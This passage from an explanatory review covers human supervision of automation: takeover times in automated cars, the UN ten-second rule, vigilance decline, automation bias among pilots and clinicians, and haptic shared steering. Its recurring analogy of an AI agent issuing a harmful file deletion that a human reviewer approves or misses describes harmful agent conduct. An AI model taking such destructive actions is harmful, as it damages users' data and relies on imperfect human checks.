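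Mean takeover times include time that drivers chose to take, so an engineer who reads them as the time drivers need will be misled. Response times at an approval prompt are even harder to interpret, because a programmer who answers after four minutes may have been checking the folder or making coffee.

### Predicting a takeover time

Zhang and colleagues also fitted an equation that estimates the mean takeover time from several factors at once. It predicts the natural logarithm of the time, written ln, because the means bunch together at the short end and spread out at the long end. Take a level 3 car that gives an audible request in an urgent situation. The driver is busy with something visual but has empty hands, and no other road users affect the decision. The equation gives:

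ln(time) = 1.0620 + 0.2850 (level 3) − 0.2129 (sound alert) + 0.0975 (visual activity) − 0.4658 (high urgency) = 0.7658

time = e^0.7658 = 2.15 seconds

Because the equation gives the logarithm of the takeover time, adding a term multiplies the time. A handheld device adds 0.2310 to the logarithm, which multiplies the time by 1.26 and gives 2.71 seconds. If urgency is low, the last term drops out and the result is 3.43 seconds. Without the sound, the original case would take 2.66 seconds.

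The driver watching a film on the motorway with worn lane markings is a case of medium urgency, because the car might drift into the next lane. The urgency term is therefore −0.2193 and the estimated takeover time is 2.75 seconds, which would leave a buffer of 5.25 of the eight available seconds.

The same equation gives 1.62 seconds for an urgent takeover from level 2, but moving a driver from level 3 to level 2 would not necessarily make the takeover half a second faster. Studies of level 3 tended to give people more time to take over and more to do, and Zhang and colleagues think these differences may explain the gap. The equation also leaves a lot out. Nearly four-fifths of the unexplained variation lies between studies rather than within them, probably because the studies differed in ways that few papers report, such as how loud the signal was or how tired the drivers were.

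Almost all of these numbers come from simulators, and only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Drivers who know they cannot be hurt may feel less need to hurry, and average takeover times on public roads have been far shorter. Zhang and colleagues expect the direction of the effects to carry over to real driving better than the times themselves.

### Why a mean is a poor basis for safety

Takeover times typically have a long tail, with most drivers near the average and a few far slower. If a carmaker gives drivers 7 seconds because the average driver takes 2.7, that average is little help in judging whether the slow drivers, who matter most here, have enough time.

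A rough calculation gives an idea of the size of that tail. It assumes that individual takeover times have a mean of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.4 seconds, and that they follow a log-normal distribution, which means that their logarithms form the familiar bell curve. The curve's variance (σ²), standard deviation (σ) and centre (μ) are:

σ² = ln(1 + (1.4 ÷ 2.7)²) = 0.238, so σ = 0.488

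μ = ln(2.7) − 0.238 ÷ 2 = 0.874

On a log scale, 7 seconds is then (ln 7 − 0.874) ÷ 0.488 = 2.20 standard deviations above the centre, so about 1.4 per cent of drivers, or one in 70, would take longer. With a budget of 5 seconds, 6.6 per cent would be late, and with 10 seconds, about 0.2 per cent.

This calculation assumes a standard deviation of 1.4 seconds. Zhang and colleagues report 1.45 seconds, but that is the spread of the 520 means, not of individual drivers' times. In the 28 conditions that Liang and colleagues list as examples, the standard deviation ranges from 0.80 to 1.84 seconds, so 1.4 is plausible. The assumed shape of the distribution matters just as much. If the times themselves followed a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation, only 0.1 per cent would exceed 7 seconds.

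People hurry when they have less time, so a distribution measured under one time budget may overstate how many drivers will be late under a shorter one. Estimates can also be too low, because researchers usually leave drivers who never respond, and so have no takeover time, out of the reported mean. If one driver in 100 never responded and the rest followed the assumed distribution, the share who were too late at 7 seconds would rise from 1.4 to 2.4 per cent.

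Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a longer mean takeover time also had a wider spread, with a correlation of 0.82, so the mean carries some information about slow drivers. But they say their analysis cannot be used to estimate the likelihood of crashes or to set a safe time budget. Accidents may come from extremely rare cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and an experiment with 30 alert volunteers will almost never include one.

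### Quick takeovers and good ones

A driver can respond quickly and still drive badly. Gold and colleagues measured how hard their participants braked and swerved, and compared them with 13 people who had driven the same route by hand without any warning. With 5 seconds to respond, drivers taking over from automation reached an average acceleration of 6.81 m/s², about 70 per cent of the acceleration of a falling object, compared with 2.89 m/s² for those driving by hand. With 7 seconds, the figures were 5.67 and 1.78 m/s².

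Three of the 15 drivers who had 5 seconds to take over from the automation stopped completely or swerved onto the hard shoulder, though the situation did not call for either. Most of those who moved into the middle lane did not look over their shoulder first. The lane was empty, but if there had been a car in the blind spot, a successful takeover could have been a collision.

Gold and colleagues concluded that drivers with less time to take over react faster but generally worse. Their acceleration figures support this only weakly, because the difference between the 5-second and 7-second automation groups was not statistically significant. The needless stops and the missing mirror and shoulder checks are better evidence.

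The comparison with driving by hand is more revealing. Hand drivers given 5 seconds acted after 1.23 seconds, with 3.77 seconds left. These figures leave out one person who changed lanes before the crash came into view. The automation group given 7 seconds had slightly more time left when they acted, 4.11 seconds, but their accelerations were about twice as high. The extra time did not fully make up for not having followed the traffic. Only five people drove by hand in the 5-second condition, so this needs a larger test.

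Drivers can also take much longer to regain stable control than to make their first input, as they did in Maggi's experiments. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, takeover requests that indicated where the hazard was did not shorten takeover time, but they might help a driver choose the right response.

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure a good takeover. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators, from sideways acceleration to heart rate and reported comfort, and warned that the choice of indicator can reverse a study's conclusion. For example, some researchers count a takeover as successful if the car always stays several seconds from a collision, but a driver can do this by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable and may endanger the car behind.

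Similarly, the programmer who presses the stop button within two seconds halts the deletion but still has to find out which files are gone and whether a backup exists. An experiment that recorded only the button press would miss most of the recovery.

### Choosing a time budget

If takeover times vary so much, any fixed budget will be too short for some drivers and needlessly long for others. Liang and colleagues propose an adaptive budget. The car would predict how long this driver will need in this situation and then add a buffer:

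time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

This rearranges the earlier definition of the buffer. An experimenter calculates the buffer after the takeover, but a designer has to choose it before the request, partly to allow for a wrong prediction.

In the 2025 preprint of their review, Liang and colleagues expected a good buffer to be small. In the 2026 journal version, they suggest it may have to be two to three times as long as the takeover time. They calculated the buffer by subtracting observed takeover times from the time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds that previous experimenters had recommended. The buffer averaged 6.00 seconds and the takeover time 2.65 seconds.

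These figures summarise recommendations from researchers with different goals. One team judged 10 seconds acceptable because it wanted takeovers to be efficient as well as safe. In another study, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. Recommendations also depend on which budgets the experimenters tried. An experiment by Li and colleagues tested the buffer more directly, comparing 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, and found that 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below a limit set in advance. Speed also matters, since in one study a budget of 7 seconds was too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

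Liang and colleagues expect takeovers to improve as the time budget grows, reach a peak and then slowly get worse. The rise has good support, including a 2022 meta-analysis by Weaver and DeLucia, which found that time budgets affect both takeover time and performance. The decline is less certain, because Liang and colleagues combine safety with efficiency and comfort in a single outcome and expect safety itself to stay high after the peak. If the outcome were crashes alone, the curve would level off, unless drivers began to ignore early requests as false alarms. Nobody has yet fitted this curve to data, but Liang and colleagues describe the experiments needed to do so.

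Predicting takeover time is also difficult. Sensors in the wheel and pedals can show whether drivers are physically ready, and cameras can track their eyes. In one passage, Liang and colleagues call both kinds of signal ready for use, but their table rates the evidence on visual attention as still emerging. Wearable sensors might detect mental strain, though movement and electrical noise easily disturb them.

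An accurate prediction of a driver's takeover time helps only if the car can warn the driver early enough. When the handover is planned, as at a motorway exit, the car can give a slow driver an earlier warning. If a lorry ahead drops its load, the time available depends on how soon the sensors detect it. Zhang and colleagues therefore want engineers to build sensors with a longer range, and they doubt that a short takeover time is always worth aiming for. At 120 km/h, each additional second of warning requires another 33 metres of range.

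### The ten-second rule

Regulators have had to choose a number despite these uncertainties. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep their lane and speed on motorways, at up to 130 km/h, for long periods without the driver's input. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car must bring itself to a stop, but it may not begin to do so until at least ten seconds after the request. Within the first four seconds, it must intensify the warning and add one that the driver can feel, such as a vibration or a tug of the brakes. If there is a severe failure, the car may begin stopping at once.

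Ten seconds is much longer than the average takeover time. If takeover times vary as much as assumed earlier, roughly one driver in 600 would need more. That comparison is too simple, because people given ten seconds may take longer than people given five or seven. The consequences of running out of time also differ. In Gold and colleagues' simulator, the car reached a pile of wrecked cars when the time ran out. Under the regulation, a car whose driver has not responded begins to slow down with its hazard lights on, normally at no more than 4 m/s². It may stop in a motorway lane, which is dangerous but usually less so than hitting an obstacle at full speed.

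The car has to request a takeover early enough to stop before any event known in advance, such as the end of the motorway. A car that holds 130 km/h for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs another nine seconds to stop, so the request has to come at least 19 seconds, and more than 500 metres, before the event. If the event is unexpected, the car must make the request as soon as it detects the problem.

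The regulation also requires the car to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid. At 120 km/h, a car 5 seconds from an obstacle can stop in time with steady braking at 3.3 m/s², which is below the level the regulation treats as an emergency. An approved car would therefore have to handle an obstacle like the one in Gold and colleagues' experiment by itself, whereas their simulated car left it to the driver. Many simulator studies measure how people cope with a handover that the rules are supposed to prevent. They remain useful for cases in which the car fails to detect the obstacle, although no takeover request would sound in those cases.

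Some other rules cover readiness as well as speed. The car must check for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, and at least two such signs must have confirmed availability within the last 30 seconds. Films on the car's own screens must stop when it issues a takeover request. If the driver responds only by taking hold of the wheel, the automation may switch off only once the car has confirmed that the driver is attentive, for instance because they are looking mainly at the road ahead. This should prevent some blind takeovers, although a driver can look at the road for a second without understanding what is happening.

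Like the car, an AI agent halfway through a task needs a planned way to stop, and its developer has to decide in advance what a safe stopping point would be.

The ten-second rule comes from a version of the regulation that took effect in January 2023, and countries have amended it since. A fourth supplement applies from 11 January 2026, according to the Italian transport ministry's *Supplemento 4 alla Serie 01 di Emendamenti al Regolamento 157* (2025). The summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025) lists changes to terminology and to the rules on lane changes, but none to the ten-second rule.

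A separate regulation for automated driving systems may soon govern part of this field. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum approved it in June 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the countries concerned on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. Under the change described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026), Regulation No 157 would not apply to lane-keeping systems approved under the new rules.

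## Laboratory experiments on missed failures and wrong advice

Machines can fail without the warning that a takeover request gives a driver, or they can give wrong advice. A person then has to notice the problem unprompted. Psychologists first studied this with people watching for faint signals, and later with people supervising automation.

### Long watches and rare targets

Norman Mackworth, whose half-hour limit Bainbridge cited, built a test to imitate the work of wartime radar operators. A pointer moved around a blank clock face in small steps, one per second. Occasionally it made a double step, which the observer had to report. Observers missed about 16 per cent of the double steps in the first half hour and about 26 per cent in the second. They got only slightly worse over the rest of the two-hour watch, so most of the vigilance decrement came in the first hour.

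Partly automated driving produces a similar decline. In one simulator experiment, drivers spent 40 minutes watching for hazards that the car might not handle. They detected fewer hazards as the drive went on, and did worse when the monitoring was more demanding. They also reported high workload and stress, which suggests that watching a machine is tiring even though it looks like doing nothing.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they haven't been watching for long. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to checking luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. This suggests that as a machine improves and its failures become rarer, the people supervising it will miss a larger share of them.

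### Two reasons for a miss

A person may miss a failure because they can't tell it from normal operation, or because they have a suspicion but are reluctant to raise the alarm. Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on radar, separates the two by counting false alarms as well as hits:

ability: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

reluctance: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

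Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. Suppose a programmer reviews an agent's commands and at first flags 84 per cent of the harmful ones and 16 per cent of the good ones. An hour later the programmer flags only 69 per cent of the harmful ones. The false alarms show what has changed:

| | Harmful commands flagged | Good commands flagged | Ability (d′) | Reluctance (c) |
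|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Later, if more reluctant | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Later, if less able | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |

A reviewer who has become less able to spot failures may need a rest or a clearer display. If the reviewer has only become reluctant to report them, an employer could help more by being more tolerant of false alarms.

Wolfe and colleagues later traced the misses of rare targets mainly to observers' reluctance to report them. The cause of the decline during a long watch is more disputed. In 1979 Raja Parasuraman found that observers became less able to detect targets when events came quickly and each had to be compared with a standard held in memory. Someone who checks fast-moving commands against a remembered idea of what is normal is in much the same position. But Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that some apparent losses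 of ability may be statistical artefacts, because observers who rarely raise false alarms provide too little data to distinguish lost ability from greater reluctance.

Reluctance can also be perfectly sensible. On the same assumptions as Sheridan and Parasuraman's rule, the level of reluctance with the lowest expected cost is:

best c = (1 ÷ d′) × ln[(P(no failure) × cost of a false alarm) ÷ (P(failure) × cost of a miss)]

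For a reviewer with a d′ of 2, with a miss again weighted at 1,000 and a false alarm at 5, the best c is −0.35 when one command in 100 is harmful. The reviewer should then flag 91 per cent of harmful commands and 26 per cent of good ones. If the agent improves until only one command in 10,000 is harmful, the best c rises to 1.96. The reviewer should then let through 83 per cent of the harmful commands, because catching more would mean stopping too many good ones. Greater diligence would not change this. Catching most of the harmful commands would be worthwhile only if the reviewer could tell the commands apart better or check a suspicion more easily.

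### Reliable machines and divided attention

Watching for failures is rarely a supervisor's only job. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. Participants kept the aircraft on course by hand and managed its fuel while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed.

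For some participants, the routine detected the same number of malfunctions in every ten-minute period, either 14 or 9 out of 16. For others, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. People with the constant routine caught about a third of the malfunctions it missed, while those with the changing routine caught about four-fifths. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. Some people in the constant group had a routine that missed nearly half of all malfunctions, so predictability seems to have encouraged people to stop checking even when the routine performed poorly.

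When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. This suggests that complacency, the researchers' term for reduced checking, is partly a decision about where to spend attention. It is harder to tell whether the decision was a bad one, because the experiment set no standard for how often a person with two other tasks should have looked. The effect is also not inevitable, since in an earlier simulation of air traffic control, people did not become worse at detecting conflicts between aircraft when a computer helped them.

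Complacent people assume that nothing is wrong when the machine raises no alert. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) also tested what people do when a machine gives wrong advice. Student volunteers flew a simulated aircraft, some with a computer aid that pointed out events and recommended responses. The aid was usually right, and all the volunteers could see instruments that were always right.

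The aid failed to report a few events. People without an aid responded correctly to 97 per cent of these events, and people with one to 59 per cent. Failing to act because the aid gave no alert is an error of omission. A few times, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted. Following such a recommendation is an error of commission, and users did so about 65 per cent of the time. The omission figures are easier to interpret because the unaided group's results show how hard the events were to spot.

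*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found complacency and automation bias in both experts and novices. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias.

### Drivers who looked and still crashed

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested whether making people look at the road stops them from missing failures. On a Swedish test track, 106 employees of Volvo Cars each sat at the wheel of a car that steered itself and kept its distance from the car ahead at up to 70 km/h. After half an hour, the car ahead swerved around an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag in the lane, leaving the participant about three seconds to react. The obstacle had also been briefly visible from a bend, 14 seconds before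 the car would reach it.

In the first experiment, 30 people received only a general instruction to supervise, and the car braked for the obstacle by itself. More than a third looked away from the road for over eight seconds at a stretch during the drive, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

The other 76 people had a car that would not brake for the obstacle and that reminded them to watch the road whenever they looked away for too long. Sixteen read a manual that made the driver responsible for safety. The remaining 60 had half an hour of training, including a video explaining that the car did not detect objects on the road and that the driver had to brake or steer around them.

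The reminders increased the share of time drivers spent looking at the road between 15 and 10 seconds before the obstacle, from 76 per cent in the first experiment to 93 per cent. Yet 21 of the 76 drivers, or 28 per cent, hit the obstacle. Holding the wheel did not help. Of 30 drivers whom the car also reminded to keep their hands on the wheel, nine crashed, seven of them while holding it. Of the 30 trained drivers without that reminder, seven crashed.

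Many of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act. They rated their trust in it at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the obstacle. One driver reasoned that since the car had always braked correctly for the vehicle ahead, it would surely deal with something directly in front of it. These drivers had apparently learned more from half an hour of faultless driving than from their training.

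An earlier failure did not reliably make drivers cautious, either. Halfway through the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 drivers did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the rubbish bag.

To avoid a crash, a driver has to see the obstacle, realise that the car will not respond, and act in time. An eye-tracking camera can check only the first of these. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, supports this distinction. It found no consistent evidence that drivers of a level 2 car looked at hazards later than people driving by hand, but the level 2 drivers made their first manoeuvre significantly later. Similarly, a programmer may read every word of a deletion command and still approve it, believing that the agent has already checked for a backup.

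Attention still mattered on the test track. Among the 60 trained drivers, 38 per cent of those who crashed had looked away in the last five seconds, compared with 7 per cent of those who did not crash. The trust ratings are weaker evidence than they appear, because drivers gave them after the event and may have used trust to explain a mistake. Some drivers knew that hitting a rubbish bag on a test track would do little harm, and two of the five who hit it in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene. No group drove by hand, so we don't know how many of the 28 per cent who crashed did so because of the automation. But the result does show that watching the road and holding the wheel are not enough to keep every driver from crashing.

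### Does more automation make recovery worse?

These experiments mostly compare people who supervise a machine with people who don't, or one way of keeping supervisors alert with another. A designer also needs to know how much to automate. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation, to test the predicted trade-off between routine performance and recovery from failure. The researchers counted a machine as more automated if it did more of the work at one stage of a task, or took over a later stage as well.

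Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated how closely the rankings agreed, using Kendall's tau. This correlation runs from −1 to +1, and a positive value means the outcome rose with the degree of automation.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
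| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages fit the prediction, but the results varied widely. For instance, workload rose strongly with automation in two of the experiments. The method also uses only ranks, so a designer can't learn from it whether people recover slightly or disastrously worse.

Onnasch and colleagues found a possible threshold between machines that only gather or analyse information and machines that also select actions. In the six experiments that compared the two kinds, more automation was correlated with better routine performance (+0.68) and with worse performance after a failure (−0.90). The team suggested that choosing actions keeps people familiar with the situation, so they can carry on when the machine stops. If so, a programmer who picks a folder from an agent's list would be better placed to recover from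 a failure than one who approves the agent's pick.

However, the −0.90 is based on little evidence. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and they shared authors with each other and with the meta-analysis. The team also noticed the pattern only after collecting the results. The threshold is therefore only a plausible idea for designers to try.

In nearly all of the 18 experiments, the participants were students or other novices. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same trade-off among licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews followed realistic procedures by hand or with a computerised aid that offered three degrees of automation. Their situation awareness increased with automation, contrary to the prediction. Jamieson and Skraaning found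 neither the expected change in workload nor worse performance after a failure. These results fitted their earlier doubts about applying such models to complex work.

In their reply, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defended the trade-off, which they compare to tall trees falling harder. (DOA stands for degree of automation.) They made several objections:

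- The failure was a valve that did not close. The aid itself kept working, and could even have helped the crew deal with the valve.
- The experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and recovery.
- The test of situation awareness asked how important various plant readings were, which an experienced operator may know without knowing what the readings currently are.
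- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference.
- When asked directly, the operators rated the more automated versions as more likely to leave them out of the loop.

The objection about the valve is only partly convincing. Plant faults are a large part of what operators have to handle, and they may not care much whether a fault is in the valve or the software. But the prediction is about people who lose help they have come to rely on, and these crews never lost it. They also faced a stuck valve in all four scenarios, so they were probably expecting trouble after the first one.

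The small number of crews matters most, because a study of eight crews that finds no difference can't show that there is none. The meta-analysis includes only three experiments with experts, so it also provides little evidence about professionals. Wickens and colleagues call the question open for real work settings. Settling it would take an experiment in which many professional crews unexpectedly lose their aid, at several degrees of automation.

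### Wrong advice given to doctors

Experiments with professionals are easier to run in medicine, because a researcher can attach a false suggestion to a real scan. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build up the radiologists' confidence. Of the next 40, the researchers had made 12 wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

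| Experience | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group did far worse when the suggestion was wrong. The table does not show how the radiologists performed without suggestions, so some of the gap may be due to correct suggestions improving their performance.

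*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) includes that missing comparison. Clinicians decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. On their own, they chose the right treatment in 62 per cent of cases. When 125 of them also saw inaccurate AI advice, their accuracy fell to 50 per cent. Another 134 used an AI that could withhold advice that was likely to be wrong, and their accuracy was 55 per cent. But when advice was withheld, clinicians more often missed a condition or left it untreated. They may have taken the lack of advice as a sign that nothing was wrong, much as Skitka's volunteers did.

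Training has not removed the effect. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Each worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases. This group scored about 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for physicians whose advice was free of errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training reduced the harm from the errors.

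*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that showing doctors the AI's reasons does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases their trust in a wrong recommendation. The review also reports that people defer to an answer more often when it is harder to confirm independently.

Some of this deference may not depend on the advice coming from a machine. Susanne Gaube and colleagues gave physicians human-written advice and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), inaccurate advice made the physicians significantly less accurate regardless of its label. A second human reviewer who sees the first reviewer's conclusion could therefore make similar mistakes.

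*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who had no stake in the answer and often wanted to finish quickly. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own work. The mammogram results are an exception, since radiologists read mammograms for a living.

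People also reject good advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0 per cent of trials, and cadets at the US military academy at West Point did so in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. A warning that only makes people more suspicious could lead them to reject even more correct advice. In signal detection terms, it would make them more willing to disagree with the machine without improving their ability to tell when they should.

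The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the strength and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. If so, designers and employers can do more to reduce the bias than the 2010 review suggested, though none of these trials shows a measure that eliminates it.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Researchers can compare groups fairly by planting the same errors for every participant. The results are good evidence that wrong advice causes mistakes, but much weaker evidence of how often such mistakes happen at work, because the experimenters choose how many errors to plant and how convincing to make them.

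*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation (2026)* reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without an AI. The researchers recorded the AI's own mistakes instead of inventing any. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3 per cent. In 93 of the 120, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's error, but in 81 of those 93, the diagnosis made without the AI had also been wrong. Only 12 changed from right to wrong, so counting the matches alone would overstate how much the pathologists deferred to the AI.

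Those 12 make up only 0.2 per cent of all observations, and the AI improved diagnoses far more often than it harmed them. But at most 39 of the 120 cases could have had a correct diagnosis without the AI. So when the AI was wrong and the pathologist would otherwise have been right, the AI's error prevailed at least 31 per cent of the time.

At that natural error rate, a doctor would have to read about 530 cases to see as many wrong suggestions (12) as Dratsch's radiologists saw in 40. The radiologists had far more reason to become suspicious, yet many still followed the wrong suggestions. Rarer errors might be even easier to miss, as Wolfe's tools were. But months of using the same system might teach a doctor which kinds of cases it gets wrong. Experimenters usually plant failures at random, so their participants have no such pattern to learn.

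Short sessions also leave out other parts of the job. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials of language models in diagnosis have used fixed written cases or structured tasks. In a real consultation, doctors can ask another question or order a test before deciding, so they have more chances to discover that the advice is wrong. But they also have other patients waiting, which could make wrong advice easier to miss, since Parasuraman's volunteers stopped catching failures only when they had something else to do.

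## Experiments in which person and machine steer together

Several of the drivers who crashed on the Swedish test track were holding the wheel while the car steered. Some engineers think drivers would catch more failures if they kept steering and a machine only helped them. This is a form of shared control, which theory predicts will keep people engaged but also bring conflict and dependence.

### Two forces on one wheel

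In haptic (touch-based) shared control, a motor adds force to a steering wheel, pedal or joystick that a person is also moving. If a car drifts left, the driver feels the wheel pull gently right and can go along with the pull or push against it. The position of the steering wheel still determines where the car goes.

The simplest version works like a spring between the wheel and an angle that the machine has calculated:

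total torque = driver torque + K × (machine's target angle − actual angle)

Torque is turning force, measured in newton metres (Nm). K is the stiffness of the spring, which sets the machine's authority. If K is zero, the driver steers alone. If K is very high, the driver can't turn the wheel away from the target angle, so the machine is in effect driving.

Suppose a driver sees a fallen branch that the machine has not detected. The driver needs to turn the wheel 20 degrees, but the machine's target is still straight ahead, or zero degrees. The wheel also springs back towards the centre by itself, so holding it in place takes 0.1 Nm for every degree. The total torque must therefore be 2 Nm, and the driver has to supply that plus enough to cancel the guidance:

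with K = 0.1 Nm per degree: driver torque = 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 4 Nm

with K = 0.4 Nm per degree: driver torque = 2 + 0.4 × 20 = 10 Nm

On a wheel with a radius of 20 centimetres, 10 Nm is a push of 50 newtons at the rim, the most force that UN Regulation No 171 allows an override to require. A driver who applied only 4 Nm against the stronger guidance would turn the wheel 8 degrees and might hit the branch.

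On an ordinary bend, the stronger guidance works better. If the correct steering wheel angle is 10 degrees and the driver lets go, the wheel settles at 5 degrees with the weaker guidance and at 8 with the stronger. Stronger guidance (a higher K) therefore helps more when the machine is right and does more harm when it is wrong.

Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, call the strength of the guidance its level of haptic authority. They set out four rules for designers:

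1. The person always remains in control, but can experience or start smooth shifts of authority.
2. The person gets continuous feedback about what the automation is doing and where its limits are.
3. The person interacts with the automation continuously.
4. The person performs better, has less work to do, or both.

The first rule limits K, because the motor must never be stronger than the driver. It also rules out the sudden handover that follows most takeover requests. Designers often explain shifts in control by comparing the car to a horse, whose rider loosens the reins to let it choose the path and tightens them to take over.

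### Lane keeping, obstacles and speed

Guidance helps people stay in their lane. Abbink and colleagues cite a 2005 experiment by Griffiths and Gillespie in which drivers followed the lane at least 30 per cent better with guidance, while the visual demand of driving fell by about 29 per cent. But Griffiths and Gillespie also placed obstacles in the middle of the path the machine was following. Drivers with guidance worked harder to get around them, and hit more of them, than drivers without it.

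Guidance can also help people avoid obstacles. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) cites an experiment in which drivers had 1.4 seconds before contact. They hit 15.2 per cent of the obstacles with guidance and 21.2 per cent without it. In another design, by Della Penna and colleagues, the motor made the wheel looser around the angle that led straight into the obstacle. Drivers chose which side to pass on, and the motor then helped them turn that way. They crashed less often, used less force and responded at least a tenth of a second sooner than without guidance. Abbink and colleagues take this as a sign that drivers were responding partly by reflex, as people do when someone nudges their arm.

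Drivers may offset some of the safety benefit of steering guidance by driving faster. In *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?* (Melman and colleagues, 2017), 24 people drove a simulated car 1.8 metres wide along a winding lane 2.2 metres wide. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) reports that guidance reduced their average distance from the lane centre from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres but raised their average speed from 105.7 to 113.3 km/h. A car at the higher speed has about 15 per cent more kinetic energy in a crash, and the 1.3-centimetre improvement seems too small to justify that. Melman's team also tested guidance that faded out between 125 and 130 km/h, which prevented the increase in speed.

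### When the guidance stops

People who get used to guidance may steer badly when it disappears. To measure this after-effect, researchers had 32 people drive a simulated single-lane road at 100 km/h, once by hand and four times with different kinds of guidance. Near the end of each guided drive, the guidance switched off without warning just before a bend. The table gives each driver's largest distance from the lane centre, averaged across drivers, for that bend and for an identical one earlier in the drive.

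| Type of guidance | Earlier bend, guidance on | Later bend, guidance just off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 cm | 46 cm |
| Only when the car was about to stray more than 50 cm | 42 cm | 46 cm |
| Continuous | 34 cm | 56 cm |
| Continuous, twice as strong | 27 cm | 68 cm |

The guidance that helped drivers most while it worked also did the most harm when it stopped, although only the strongest version was significantly worse than no guidance. The after-effects passed quickly, but drivers had at most about seven minutes to get used to each system, and nobody has shown what happens after months of use.

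Guidance that acted only near the limit caused no measurable after-effects and prevented large errors as well as continuous guidance did. However, most drivers could not have noticed that it had switched off, because it had rarely been active. Drivers usually did notice when continuous guidance switched off.

The researchers also recorded how hard people pushed on the wheel. Under the strongest guidance, some drivers resisted the motor and others almost let go. Letting go was tempting because the motor alone would have kept the car an average of 16 centimetres from the lane centre, compared with 23 for the average person steering by hand. But when a driver lets go, shared control becomes traded control without anyone having decided on the change.

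Drivers who had been pushing against continuous guidance tended to swing towards the inside of the bend when the guidance suddenly stopped. Based on the formula, this may be because the machine's part of the torque drops to zero at once, while the driver's part briefly stays the same.

### Adjusting authority to the driver

Since grip and push reveal something about the driver, a car could adjust K in response to them. In *Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control*, Zwaan, Petermeijer and colleagues (2018) note that high authority improves driving but causes large torque conflicts, which drivers dislike. They propose two algorithms that vary the stiffness during the drive.

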